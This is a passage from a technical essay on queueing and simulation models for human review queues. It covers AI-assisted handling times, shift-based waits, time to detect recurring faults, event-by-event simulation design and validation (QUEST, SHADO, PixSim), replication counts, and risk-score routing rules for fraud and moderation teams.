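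The model treats the team as a single server with one hour of attention available per hour. If an average of 0.5 tasks arrive an hour, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the average wait is almost five hours by hand and 3.1 hours with AI. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Below that rate, AI makes the average wait longer because the extra variation in handling times adds more delay than the saved time removes. Above it, the manual team is so close to its limit that any reduction in work shortens the queue considerably, so the wait is shorter with AI.

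A planner can test a tool with measured times. AI assistance shortens the average wait only if

(1 + CV² with AI)/(1 + CV² by hand) < (mean by hand/mean with AI)² × (1 − ρ with AI)/(1 − ρ by hand)

At 0.5 tasks an hour, the left side is 2.05 and the right side is 1.59, so the tool fails the test. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the right side is 3.25 and the tool passes.

Two further calculations make the result look less worrying for this example. At half a task an hour, the wait is nine minutes longer with AI, but the work takes nine minutes less, so the average time from arrival to completion is 93 minutes either way. The second calculation changes when rework happens. In the model, the team does rework immediately after the check, as one long job, but in practice an error often comes back days later as a new case. If rework returned at random times and joined the queue separately, the manual queue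 would have shorter waits only below about 0.52 tasks an hour, and only by about a minute.

The model also covers teams already overloaded. If 1.1 tasks arrive an hour and each takes an hour by hand, the backlog grows without limit. Using the figures above, at least 61% of tasks would have to go through the AI route for the team to keep up. Bartolucci and Vivo stress that this result depends on counting all the rework. If another department corrects the errors, that work will be missing from the team's log, and the tool will look better than it is for the organisation.

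These results are theoretical and use chosen inputs. The squared CV is the hardest input to measure because it depends on rare, long rework cases that may appear only months after launch.

### The floor set by shifts

Even unlimited staff can't open a case while the office is closed. Suppose cases arrive evenly over 24 hours, staff work for eight, and someone opens every case the moment the office is open. A third of cases arrive during the shift and don't wait. The rest wait for anything up to 16 hours, so the chance of waiting longer than t hours is

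(16 − t)/24

This equals one half at 4 hours and one twentieth at 14.8 hours, so the median wait is 4 hours and the 95th percentile is 14.8 hours, regardless of how many people work the shift.

| Hours when staff are present | Median wait | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One eight-hour shift, every day | 4 hours | 14.8 hours |
| One eight-hour shift, Monday to Friday | 8.8 hours | 55.6 hours |
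| Two four-hour shifts with eight-hour gaps, every day | 2 hours | 7.4 hours |
| Sixteen hours in a row, every day | 0 | 6.8 hours |

Closing at weekends greatly lengthens the tail, because a case that arrives just after closing on Friday waits 64 hours. Splitting one eight-hour shift into two shorter shifts cuts both percentiles in half without adding staffed hours, although few people may want to work at 03:00. TSPA similarly suggests spreading reviewers across time zones.

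Real waits are longer because the night's cases are already queued when the office opens. If the invented operation's 110 reviews arrived evenly around the clock, about 73 would be in the queue each morning. Two reviewers would need seven hours to clear them while handling the day's new arrivals. Even a case that arrived just as the office opened would wait nearly five hours.

### Noticing a recurring fault

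The calculations so far follow one case, but a software fault affects many, and the organisation can respond to all of them once a reviewer recognises the fault in one. Noticing the fault can take much longer than the wait for review of any single case, because most affected cases may never reach a person.

Suppose a fault affects five cases an hour. The system sends 10% of them to a person, and reviewers recognise the fault in 60% of those. Recognitions then occur at an average rate of 5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3 an hour. If affected cases arrive at random, the time to the first recognition follows an exponential distribution:

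median = ln(2)/0.3 = 2.3 hours

95th percentile = ln(20)/0.3 = 10 hours

These times assume that a reviewer opens each case at once. By the median time, the fault has affected about 12 cases, and by the 95th percentile about 50. Adding the waits from the Erlang C example gives:

| Arrangement | Median | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No queue | 2.3 hours | 10.0 hours |
| Two posts | 3.1 hours | 10.8 hours |
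| Three posts | 2.4 hours | 10.0 hours |
| Two posts, with 20% of affected cases sent to people | 2.4 hours | 7.0 hours |

A third post brings the median close to its value with no queue but barely changes the 95th percentile, since most of that time passes before a recognisable case reaches anyone. Sending twice as many affected cases to people shortens both, but it adds half a case an hour to the queue, which raises the average wait for every review from 42 to 74 minutes. Half a case is an optimistic figure, because nobody yet knows which cases the fault affects, and the operation would probably have to send many unaffected ones as well.

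These figures assume that each review has an independent chance of recognising the fault. But reviewers may all recognise some faults and all miss others. If 60% of faults are always recognised and 40% never are, the median time-to-alert over all faults is 3.6 hours without a queue, but there is no finite 95th percentile. Adding reviewers with the same training won't change that. A team can check which assumption is closer to the truth by giving several reviewers the same set of faulty cases and seeing whether they miss the same ones.

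The first reviewer to recognise an error may also correct it as a one-off and tell nobody. If the team reports a fault only after recognising it three times, the median time-to-alert rises to 8.9 hours and the 95th percentile to 21 hours. Even then, someone has to connect the three cases, which is difficult if different reviewers handled them and the log has no shared incident number.

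## Building, running and checking the simulation

An event-by-event simulation can include queues, shifts and handoffs between staff. The daily-hours calculation for overruns leaves out queues, the Erlang C formula for waits leaves out shifts, and neither can represent a claim that a reviewer opens and then passes to policy staff because the rules don't cover it.

### The event-by-event algorithm

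The program keeps a clock, a list of future events in time order, a queue for each route, and a record of which analysts are free. It then follows these steps:

1. Set the clock to the start of the run. Put the first arrival and every shift's start and end on the event list.
2. Take the earliest event off the list and move the clock to its time.
3. If a case arrives, assign its route, handling time and any deadline, and put the next arrival on the list. If a qualified analyst is free, start work and schedule the completion. Otherwise, put the case in the queue and schedule its expiry if it has a deadline.
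4. If an analyst completes a case, close it, send it to another route or, if she has recognised a problem, schedule an alert. Then give her the next case that she is qualified to handle.
5. If a deadline passes while a case is still waiting, remove it from the queue and record the default outcome.
6. If a shift starts, give the analysts cases from the queue. If a shift ends, stop giving them new cases and keep the queue.
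7. Return to step 2 until the run reaches its end, then record every case that is still open.

Suppose one reviewer starts at 09:00 and three cases arrive in the first ten minutes:

| Clock | Event | What the program does | Queue afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | Case A arrives | Starts A and schedules its completion for 09:12 | Empty |
| 09:05 | Case B arrives | Puts B in the queue | B |
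| 09:08 | Case C arrives, with a deadline of 09:18 | Puts C in the queue and schedules its expiry | B, C |
| 09:12 | Reviewer completes A | Closes A, starts B and schedules its completion for 09:20 | C |
| 09:18 | C's deadline passes | Removes C and records the default outcome | Empty |
| 09:20 | Reviewer completes B and recognises a problem | Schedules an alert for 09:25 | Empty |
| 09:25 | Reviewer alerts the manager | Records the time-to-alert for B | Empty |

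A planner can work through a small example like this by hand and check that the program produces the same table.

Step 6 needs a rule for cases that are open when a shift ends. If analysts stay to finish them, the overtime can be large. Long investigations are more likely than short ones to be open at closing time, and with a CV of 1, an open investigation has about two hours left on average. Five investigators with open cases would work about ten hours of overtime, which is more than the operation's 7.4 spare hours. If they pause and resume in the morning, there is no overtime, but any alert from those cases waits overnight. If a colleague restarts a case, the operation loses the hours already spent on it.

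The simulated schedule also has to include breaks and meetings. Without them, eleven analysts on eight-hour shifts would supply 88 hours of work a day instead of 66. Utilisation would then be 67% instead of 89%, and the simulated queues would be far too short.

The program should write one row to its log each time a case visits a route:

| What to log | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Case number and any shared incident number | To follow a case between routes and find linked cases |
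| When a problem arose, if there is one, and when the system flagged it | To start the time-to-alert and measure the detection lag |
| Route, time of joining the queue and time of opening | To measure the wait |
| Analyst and handling time | To add up hours and calculate utilisation |
| Whether the analyst recognised the problem, and when she alerted someone | To separate missed problems from late alerts |
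| Outcome: closed, rerouted, expired or still open | To account for every case |

The simulation marks which cases contain a problem when it creates them, so the planner can count the problems in cases the simulated reviewers never saw and the problems they missed in cases they did see. A real log can't provide these counts because it leaves out problems that nobody noticed.

### Facebook's simulator

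Facebook's QUEST has a similar design on a much larger scale. When Makhijani and colleagues described it in 2021, they believed it was the first documented use of simulation in content moderation. They built it with SimPy, a free Python library that manages the clock and the event list. Each queue is a separate process that stores its jobs in order of importance. Each reviewer is also a separate process, which repeatedly checks the queues that match the person's skills, takes the most important job, and pauses when the person logs out.

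Most of QUEST's inputs are historical records, including each job's arrival and handling time, its transfers between queues, its final label, and reviewers' skills and log-in times. The simulator copies the settings that Facebook's live system uses to assign work. It also includes the number of people who viewed each post over time, because a harmful post does more damage if it spreads while it waits. To test higher demand or fewer staff, Makhijani and colleagues resample the records in a way that roughly preserves the patterns of arrivals, review times and schedules. They can also add a one-off surge, such as 200 hours of synthetic jobs in one queue.

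Facebook had reason to simulate staffing changes before trying them, because hiring and training take a long time and are hard to reverse. Live experiments are also difficult because reviewers work on several queues, so a change to one queue affects the queues it is compared with.

Their Texas example, in which 3% more work raised average turnaround about sevenfold, is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. The hours came from historical data, but the simulator produced the turnaround times. After the move, Texas would have only seven spare hours out of 1,660, so the work would exceed capacity if jobs took 0.5% longer than expected. Reviewers in Texas could easily differ in speed by more than that from the people who previously handled the queue.

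Makhijani and colleagues say that their plots use simulated data and that they obscured the values on the vertical axes to protect company information. They describe calculating the same measures for historical and simulated data but don't publish a comparison, so outsiders can't tell how closely QUEST reproduces Facebook's real queues.

### The warm-up period

A simulation usually starts with empty queues, while a real office may begin the week with unfinished work from the week before. The first simulated days then have too little backlog, which lowers the averages. The usual solution is to run the simulation for a warm-up period before recording results.

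For a backlog that carries over from day to day, a rough measure of how long the effect of an empty start lasts is

settling time in days = 2 × (standard deviation of a day's work / spare hours a day)²

The invented operation has 7.4 spare hours and a standard deviation of 11.7 hours, so its settling time is about five working days. With a new busyness factor each morning, the standard deviation rises to 16.6 hours and the settling time to ten days. If busy days also cluster, with ρ at 0.7 as in the earlier example, the settling time is about 33 days. A planner should discard around three settling times, which is about 100 days in the last case.

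Plotting each day's backlog, averaged across many replications, also helps the planner choose a warm-up period. The average climbs at first, and the planner can discard the days before it levels off. If it never levels off, the team probably has too little capacity, and a longer warm-up won't help.

When a question is about the start of the simulated period, the results should include the early days. For example, an organisation that launches a new routing system with an empty queue wants to know what happens in the first month. The early days also matter for the 5,000-flag incident described earlier, where the simulation should begin with whatever backlog the company had when the flags arrived.

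### How many replications to run

Suppose the true overrun rate is 26%, and the planner simulates 250 independent days. The standard error of the estimated rate is

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 250) = 2.8 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about five percentage points either way, so most such runs would give a rate between 21% and 31%. Halving the margin takes four times as many simulated days. Reducing it to one point takes about 7,400 days, or roughly 30 working years, which still takes little computation.

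This formula gives too small a margin when busy days cluster, because 250 consecutive days then contain less information than 250 unrelated days. The remedy is to calculate an overrun rate for each replication and base the margin on how much those rates vary. In an invented example, 20 replications of a working year have an average overrun rate of 26% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The margin on the average is 2.09 × 4/√20, or 1.9 percentage points, where 2.09 is the t-distribution value for 20 replications.

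The range of 24% to 28% is for the average over many possible years, though a manager might read it as a promise about next year. With a standard deviation of four points, the rate in a single year could easily fall anywhere between 18% and 34%. Running more replications would make the estimate of the average more precise, but it wouldn't make next year's rate more predictable.

Percentiles need a different calculation. If a planner has n independent waits and sorts them from shortest to longest, the 95% interval for percentile p runs approximately between the waits at positions

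np ± 1.96 × √(np(1 − p))

For the 95th percentile of 1,000 waits, these are the 936th and 964th. In the two-post queue from the Erlang C example, they would be about 126 and 153 minutes, and the true 95th percentile is 137 minutes.

But waits in the same queue aren't independent. When one case waits two hours, the next probably will too. In the two-post queue, 1,000 reviews arrive in about 73 working hours, and the queue's starting level affects waits for roughly 37 hours. The 1,000 waits therefore cover only about two nearly independent stretches of time, and the real uncertainty is much larger than the interval of 126 to 153 minutes suggests.

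Resampling whole replications gives a better interval because it keeps together the cases that waited in the same queue. If there are 50 replications, the program draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, then pools their cases and calculates the 95th percentile. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Rare problems need much longer runs. If a software fault occurs once every 20 working days, a simulated year contains about 12 faults, so the 95th percentile of time-to-alert is roughly the time of the slowest alert. Collecting 1,000 faults takes 20,000 simulated working days. The planner can shorten the run by starting each replication just before a fault, but each replication should start with a backlog taken from a warmed-up run.

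### Testing every option on the same cases

Suppose a planner wants to know whether one extra hour of capacity a day would reduce overruns. If she simulates each option with different random arrivals, the plan with the extra hour may look worse because its simulated days happened to be busier. Using the same arrivals for both options removes this source of error.

The worked example shows how much difference this makes over 250 days for each option, using the normal approximation and no daily factor:

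| Change to the team | True fall in overrun rate | Margin with different days | Margin with the same days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One extra hour a day | 2.7 points | ±7.6 points | ±2.0 points |
| One extra analyst (six hours) | 13.7 points | ±6.8 points | ±4.3 points |

If the planner simulates both capacities on the same days, the extra hour changes the result only on days that bring between 66 and 67 hours of work. It can never increase the number of overruns, so the comparison has little random noise. If the planner used different days for each capacity, equally precise results would require about 14 times as many days.

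To compare two options on the same cases, the program can use separate streams of random numbers for arrivals, handling times and reviewers' mistakes, and draw all the random values for a case when it arrives. Starting both runs with the same random seed isn't enough. If one option sends an extra case to a reviewer, the program draws an extra random number for its handling time, which shifts every later draw by one place, and the two runs soon have different cases. If the options may send the same case to different routes, the program should draw a handling time for each possible route in advance.

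The planner should then subtract one option's result from the other's within each replication and calculate the margin from those differences.

### Cases that are still open

When a run ends, some cases are still waiting. These are often the slowest, so leaving them out of the results can make waits look shorter than they are. Suppose 100 cases arrive, and the ten with the longest waits are still open at the end. The 95th percentile of the 90 finished cases falls between the 85th and 86th shortest waits, which is only about the 86th percentile of all 100. In the two-post queue, this error would reduce the reported 95th percentile from 137 minutes to less than 90.

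The error favours the worst plans, because a team that never reviews its hardest cases leaves more of them out of its statistics. The team could even improve its reported 95th percentile by abandoning the ten oldest cases in the queue.

The planner can avoid cutting off unfinished cases by choosing a measurement period and running the simulation beyond it until every case that arrived in the period has closed or expired. New cases should keep arriving during the extra time, because otherwise analysts would have more time for the old ones and would finish them unrealistically fast. Under some priority rules, a few cases may never reach the front of the queue, so the planner should also set a limit of, say, 30 days and report the share of cases still open after it.

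A real log, unlike a simulation, can't be run forward until the waiting cases are opened. If a case has been waiting for six hours, the team knows only that its total wait will be at least six hours. A standard method for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each length of wait, it calculates what share of the cases known to have waited that long were then opened. An analyst can combine these shares to estimate how many cases wait longer than any given time. The method assumes that cases still waiting will continue much like other cases that had waited as long. If staff deliberately leave the difficult ones until last, the estimated waits will still be too short.

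### Checks against formulas and past records

A program can contain a mistake and still produce believable numbers, so the planner should first test a version simple enough to check against a formula. With two posts, steady arrivals, exponential handling times and no shifts, the program should reproduce the Erlang C result of a 42-minute average wait. With one reviewer, six cases an hour and lognormal handling times with a CV of 2, it should reproduce the 80-minute average wait from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. The planner can then add shifts, deadlines and rerouting one at a time. If the wait jumps after a change that should barely affect it, she can check the code for that change first.

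Other checks take almost no effort. Every case must be closed, expired, waiting or in progress, so those four counts should add up to the number of arrivals. With no arrivals, analysts should work no hours, and with hundreds of analysts on duty at all times, no case should wait. The average number of cases waiting should also equal the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, by Little's law.

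These tests can show only that the program does what the planner intended. To check whether the model matches the real workload, she needs records from a period she didn't use to set the inputs. She might estimate handling times and routing shares from January to June, then run the program with July's actual arrivals and staff rota and compare its backlog with the real one each evening. If the real backlog grew to 40 hours while the simulated one stayed below 10, the model is missing something, such as sick leave or cases that claimants reopened.

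If the planner raises the handling times until the simulation matches the July data, that data has been used to set the inputs, and the planner must test the simulation on August data instead.

Using July's actual arrivals doesn't test whether the program generates realistic arrivals. To check that, the planner can simulate a few hundred artificial Julys and see whether the real month's average backlog falls within the range that covers 95% of the simulated averages. One month inside a wide range is weak evidence, because a model that predicts an average backlog anywhere between 0 and 60 hours will pass nearly every time.

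The comparison should also use the measure the organisation cares about. Suppose staff take the newest case first, but the simulation takes the oldest. Hours worked and utilisation will match, and so will the average wait, because the order doesn't change how many cases are waiting. But the slowest cases will wait much longer in the real office than in the simulation, so a planner who checks only hours and averages will wrongly trust the simulated 95th percentile.

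### Varying the assumed inputs

Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most. In the worked example, the chance of an overrun is 26% with the original inputs. The table gives the chance when each input in turn is 20% lower or higher. The figures use the normal approximation and leave out the daily factor.

| Input | Assumed value | Overrun chance if 20% lower | Overrun chance if 20% higher |
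| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productive hours per analyst | 6 | 69% | 4% |
| Investigation time | 120 min | 8% | 46% |
| Human review time | 8 min | 19% | 35% |
| Policy review time | 30 min | 19% | 34% |
| CV of investigation times | 1 | 24% | 28% |
| Audit time | 5 min | 25% | 27% |

The operation should therefore measure its analysts' productive hours first. An error in audit time hardly matters, at least while staff audit only 2% of auto-handled cases.

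A uniform 20% can be misleading because the team will know some inputs better than others. It may know the length of a human review to within 5% from thousands of logged cases. But if it has timed only 30 investigations, their average length is uncertain by about 43 minutes either way. The chance of an overrun is about 1% at the low end of that range, 77 minutes, and 59% at the high end, 163 minutes. Simulating 10,000 days instead of 250 shrinks the random error from five percentage points to less than one, but only timing more investigations would narrow this range.

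More than one input can also be wrong at once. If new staff are slow at both investigations and policy reviews, the combined effect is larger than the effect shown in either row of the table. The planner can allow for this by drawing a new set of plausible inputs at the start of each replication. The spread of results then includes uncertainty about the inputs as well as chance variation.

### How researchers tested SHADO

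SHADO simulates the workload of dispatchers, who direct trains or plan and follow flights from a control centre. Researchers at Duke University built it for the US Federal Railroad Administration. *A Systems-Theoretic Computational Model of Human Performance* (Nneji and Cummings, 2024) describes the railway version, and *A Workload Model for Designing & Staffing Future Transportation Network Operations* (Nneji, 2019) gives a fuller account that also covers an airline. SHADO's testing is documented in more detail than that of most published simulators of this kind, so readers can see what each test could detect.

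In SHADO, tasks arrive at random, wait for a dispatcher, and may expire or give way to more urgent ones. Each replication is one shift. Essential tasks can extend the shift, but other tasks still waiting when the final handover begins count as expired. This rule may suit phone calls, where callers hang up if nobody answers, but an office that carries unfinished claims over to the next day would need a different one. The results include unfinished work, with separate counts for tasks that nobody started and tasks that a dispatcher started but didn't finish.

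Nneji first compared SHADO with expected values and with Arena, a commercial simulation program, on three simple tasks. SHADO's average handling times came within 4.5% of the expected values and its numbers of arrivals within 8%. The 8% gap was for the rarest task, which was expected to arrive twice per run. It averaged 1.84 arrivals in SHADO and 1.82 in Arena, so the expected value was probably slightly off. Arena couldn't reproduce all of SHADO's advanced features, so this comparison left some of them unchecked.

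The main test used telephone records from Rio Grande Pacific, a company in Texas whose freight desk dispatches trains for 12 short railways. The records gave the percentage of each hour that dispatchers spent on calls, over six days of three eight-hour shifts. Nneji compared them with six simulated days using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates the share of hours at or below each level of utilisation in both sets of data, then finds the largest gap between the two shares.

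| Shift | Largest gap | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 12.5 points | 0.82 |
| Afternoon | 14.6 points | 0.65 |
| Overnight | 20.8 points | 0.22 |

Nneji writes that the test rejected the hypothesis that the real and simulated hours came from the same distribution. But the p-values were not below 0.05, so the test did not reject it at the 5% level. This is better for SHADO, because a rejection would have meant that the simulation differed from the records.

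However, failing to find a difference is only weak evidence that the simulated and real hours match. Each shift had only 48 real hours and 48 simulated ones, and with samples that small the gap must exceed about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the dispatcher was busy more than 70% of the time in a third of real hours, but in only a tenth of SHADO's simulated hours, the test would probably not detect the difference. Using all 300 days that Nneji had simulated would have lowered the threshold to about 20 points. Both thresholds are too low, because they treat the hours of a shift as independent.

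The researchers tested SHADO on the same days from which they had taken its inputs. A close match therefore shows that SHADO can roughly reproduce a day's workload from that day's tasks, but not that it can predict the workload on a different day.

There were no workload records for the company's other desk, which handles a commuter railway, so the researchers asked the chief dispatcher whether the simulated results looked reasonable. He agreed that they did. But Nneji and Cummings also report that he estimated the commuter desk's share of the centre's workload at 75%, while in the simulation it was between 44% and 50%, depending on the shift. He may have had another measure of workload in mind, but his agreement is still weak evidence that SHADO's figures for that desk are accurate.

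In another test, the chief dispatcher looked at two reports of monthly call time for 2017, one real and one simulated, and couldn't tell which was which. Monthly totals smooth out busy hours, so a simulator could pass this test and still be wrong about how often a dispatcher is overloaded.

For the airline test, Horizon Air dispatchers estimated on seven forms how busy they were in each hour of a usual shift, and Nneji again found no significant difference between these estimates and the simulation. The simulation's handling times also came from dispatchers' estimates, so if staff misjudged how long their tasks took, the inputs and the test data could share the same error.

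Nneji then varied how often tasks arrived and how long they took by 5%, 20% and 75% in both directions. When the average gap between tasks was 20% longer, utilisation fell by 12% to 17%, which is close to what simple arithmetic gives. The number of missed or unfinished tasks was more sensitive than utilisation, especially when tasks arrived much more often. The comparisons with company records tested only workload, so they did not check the number of missed or unfinished tasks, the output that responds most strongly to wrong inputs. SHADO also estimates how often dispatchers make mistakes, using rates from a British study of train crews, who do a different job. Nneji acknowledges this limitation and calls for better data.

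Rio Grande Pacific wanted to know how many more railways its dispatchers could handle. In the simulation, the morning dispatcher reached 100% utilisation with 36 railways, and Nneji suggests that the morning and afternoon shifts would need extra staff at around 18. These results assume that every new group of 12 railways would produce the same work as the existing 12, and the company can't test that with records from a desk that handles only 12. Duke University describes the online tool as "intended to support rather than dictate decisions". The company could add one or two railways and compare the new workload with SHADO's prediction. If the dispatchers are busier than predicted, it could hire before adding more.

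## Comparing routing rules and staffing plans

Once a simulation has passed its checks, the planner can use it to compare ways of running the operation. For example, the planner can compare a fixed routing threshold (the risk score above which the system sends a case to a person) with one that moves with the length of the queue. The planner can also change the order in which analysts take cases, the shift pattern, the team size, and what happens to a case when its deadline passes.

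Some of these changes alter the hours of work or the hours available. In the invented operation, sending ten more cases a day to human review raises the chance of an overrun from 26% to 30%, while adding a twelfth analyst lowers it to 13%. A different priority order, shift pattern or deadline rule can change who waits and who gets hurt, even if both totals stay the same.

### When the deadline passes

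If nobody has decided a case by its deadline, the organisation can release it, hold it or block it.

| Default | If the case is harmful | If the case is harmless | Effect on the workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | The thief gets the money, or the AI agent runs the destructive command | The customer notices only a short delay | The case leaves the queue but may come back as a complaint |
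| Hold | Nothing happens until someone opens the case | A claimant goes without money until then | The case stays and the backlog grows |
| Block | The harm doesn't happen | An honest customer's payment fails, or a claimant has to appeal | The case leaves the queue, but appeals and repeat attempts follow |

The choice depends largely on which mistake is easier to undo. Blocking an agent's request to delete a folder delays the work by a few minutes if the agent can ask again later, but a tenant whose rent payment is blocked on the day it is due may suffer much more harm.

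Releasing or blocking cases at the deadline also means that no case waits longer than the deadline, however few analysts there are, so the planner should report both the waiting times and the share of cases that expired.

### PixSim

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud control on Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank. Pix handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, and a bank can't reverse a transfer once it settles. Victims can ask for their money back, but fraudsters typically forward it within minutes. In 2025, the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims.

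The simulated system can pass each payment, block it, or hold it and send an alert to an analyst. The hold lasts up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and then the payment goes through, as Brazil's rules require. The baseline team has six analysts, who take alerts in order of arrival and are busy about 80% of the time.

Every parameter in the simulator must have a documented source, be calibrated to exactly one published figure, or be listed in a public register of assumptions. The length of the hold, for example, has a documented source, while the chance that fraudsters abandon an account after a report is calibrated to the average number of victims' payments that each such account receives in a month. A published figure can be used only if it dates from a period when the rules in the simulator were in force. These requirements stop a modeller from adjusting several inputs at once until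 the output looks right.

After fixing the parameters, Zeimarani and colleagues compared the simulated recovery rate with the real one. For 2025, the simulated rate was 9.6% and the actual rate was 9.0%. For February to April 2026, when new recovery rules were coming in, the simulated rate was 11.4% and the actual rate was 14.2%. They reported this as a failure to match and did not adjust the parameters.

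None of these comparisons tests the analysts' queue. Zeimarani and colleagues found no public source for handling times, so they assumed a median of 6 minutes, which gives a mean of about 7. They also assumed that analysts refuse 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of scams in which the victim authorised the payment. With the assumed mix of frauds, analysts let through nearly four in ten of the fraudulent payments they review. Zeimarani and colleagues acknowledge that the staffing and routing results depend on these assumptions.

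PixSim's figures allow a rough comparison between letting payments through when their alerts expire and blocking them. About 6.3% of alerts at baseline concern a victim's payment, which averages about R$1,700 (Brazilian reais). If 1,000 alerts expire and the payments go through, 63 victims lose about R$107,000, or about R$84,000 after the fifth or so that the simulated banks recover without any intervention. If the system blocks the payments instead, it refuses up to 937 legitimate ones. PixSim's assumptions put the harm at about R$80 for each of these, or R$75,000 in total. The two totals are too close to favour either default, especially as most of the R$80 is a guess. However, letting the payments through concentrates the harm on a few dozen people who lose about R$1,700 each, while blocking them spreads it across several hundred people who have a payment refused.

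### Staffing when the work arrives

Zeimarani and colleagues compared spreading analysts evenly over the day with scheduling the same number of analyst hours to follow the pattern of arrivals. Under a fixed routing rule, scheduling to follow arrivals reduced the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2%.

The difference is so large because a 30-minute hold leaves reviewers little time to catch up. Suppose the invented operation receives ten times its usual cases, so 1,100 reviews arrive over ten hours in the pattern given earlier, with a peak between 10:00 and 11:00. They need 147 hours of work, and sixteen reviewers on duty throughout supply 160 hours. But 22 hours of work arrive in the peak hour alone, and by noon the queue holds 9.2 hours of work. A new case then waits about 35 minutes, so it expires if the deadline is 30 minutes. The same reviewers are idle for much of the last hour.

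To match staffing to arrivals using the same 160 hours, the operation would need 24 reviewers in the peak hour and eight in the last. No rota can do this exactly, because few people will come in for one hour. Overlapping shifts, later lunches and moving meetings to the afternoon would bring staffing closer to the arrival pattern.

In PixSim, matching the rota to the arrival pattern also reduced victims' losses under the fixed rule. With six analysts, losses fell from 27% of the money at stake on an even rota to 12%. With four analysts on the matched rota, losses were 29%, only slightly worse than with six on an even rota. It therefore makes sense for a planner to try changing the rota before asking for more staff.

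### A fixed rule and a queue-aware rule

Zeimarani and colleagues ran a fixed rule and a queue-aware rule on the same simulated payments in 20 replications, first with six analysts and then with three. The fixed rule sends an alert when the risk score passes one cut-off and blocks the payment without review when it passes a higher one. The queue-aware rule never blocks a payment without review. It raises its alert cut-off as the queue grows, so a busy team receives only the riskiest payments.

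| | Six analysts | Three analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money lost, fixed rule | 12.1% | 32.0% |
| Money lost, queue-aware rule | 22.1% | 31.4% |
| Difference (fixed minus queue-aware) | −10.0 points | +0.6 points |
| Alerts expired, fixed rule | 2% | 77% |
| Alerts expired, queue-aware rule | 1% | 12% |
| Money stopped at the victim's payment, fixed rule | 56.5% | 24.4% |
| Money stopped at the victim's payment, queue-aware rule | 51.6% | 40.2% |

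With a full team, the fixed rule is clearly better, because it blocks the most suspicious payments without using any analyst time. Halving the team to three analysts removes this advantage. The difference is then +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +3.0, so the simulation results can't show which rule is better. The change of 10.6 points between the two team sizes is much more certain, and it went in the same direction in all 20 replications.

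The 77% is higher than the shortage of analysts alone would produce. The alerts would keep about five analysts busy, so three could review up to 60% of them, and only 40% would have to expire. The order in which analysts take alerts probably explains much of the difference. When they take the oldest alert first in an overloaded queue, it has only a few minutes left, so the payment often goes through before they finish the review. Taking the newest alert first would waste fewer reviews, though Zeimarani and colleagues did not test that order.

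The near-tie in money lost also depends on how PixSim models the banks. It applies the same routing rule to every transfer in the country, including those fraudsters make to move stolen money onward. Holding one of these onward transfers keeps the money where the recovery scheme can reach it. With three analysts, the fixed rule saves 27% of the money this way and the queue-aware rule saves 16%. A single bank couldn't rely on other banks to hold these transfers. If only money stopped at the victim's own payment counts, the queue-aware rule leads by 16 points.

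### A reversal that did not hold up

Zeimarani and colleagues then tried teams of four and five to find where the fixed rule loses its lead. These runs used the first ten of the 20 replications:

| Analysts | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 13.1% | 22.0% | −8.9 points |
| 5 | 18.1% | 22.4% | −4.4 points |
| 4 | 29.0% | 24.4% | +4.6 points |
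| 3 | 34.1% | 31.9% | +2.1 points |

With four analysts, the queue-aware rule appeared to perform better. The interval ran from +3.1 to +6.2 points, so chance seemed an unlikely explanation. But this was the most striking of four comparisons, and the most striking result tends to be one that luck has exaggerated. Zeimarani and colleagues therefore wrote down that they would accept the reversal only if a new interval lay entirely above zero, then ran ten more replications. The new difference was +1.7 points, with an interval from −1.6 to +5.1, so they did not accept the reversal.

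The first ten replications seem to have favoured the queue-aware rule at every team size. With three analysts, for example, it led by 2.1 points in those ten but by only 0.6 in all 20. Anyone who tests dozens of combinations of thresholds and rotas will run into the same problem and should rerun the apparent winner on new replications before recommending it.

The table also shows that the value of an extra analyst depends on the routing rule. A fifth analyst cuts losses by 11 points under the fixed rule but only 2 points under the queue-aware rule. A planner who sets the team size before choosing the routing rule could easily hire the wrong number of people.

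Both rules need risk scores that separate the dangerous payments from the rest. Zeimarani and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the scores and measured their quality by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. At an AUC of 0.87, so many payments had nearly the maximum score that the queue-aware rule couldn't raise its cut-off. It sent all of these payments to the analysts, and 99% of the alerts expired. At an AUC of 0.70, the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days, and the assumed harm was more than seven times the money at risk from fraud.

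Another version of the queue-aware rule alerts on the top share of each hour's scores and shrinks that share as the queue grows. It kept working down to an AUC of about 0.82, but with good scores and half the team, it lost 8.5 points more than the original version.

### Why the best threshold moves

PixSim compares a few ready-made rules. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, instead ask which rule would be best, using a mathematical model of a queue with a fixed team. Their answer is to send a case to a reviewer when

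expected cost of an automated error ≥ cost of the review + cost of the extra congestion

The last term changes with the queue. Suppose one reviewer receives six cases an hour and can finish 7.5, at an average of eight minutes each, so the queue shrinks by an average of 1.5 cases an hour. If an extra case arrives when she has nothing to do, the office holds one more case than it otherwise would until she is next idle. That takes an average of 40 minutes, so the extra case adds 40 minutes of total delay. If ten cases are already there, she needs an average of 7.3 hours to clear the queue, and the same eight-minute review adds 7.3 hours of total delay.

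Suppose also that an hour of delay costs 1 and a wrong decision costs 20. Ignoring the reviewer's pay, a case that arrives when she has no others is worth reviewing if the system has at least a 3.3% chance of being wrong. With ten cases waiting, that chance must be at least 37%. The increase would be smaller under an optimal rule, because the system would also send her fewer of the later cases.

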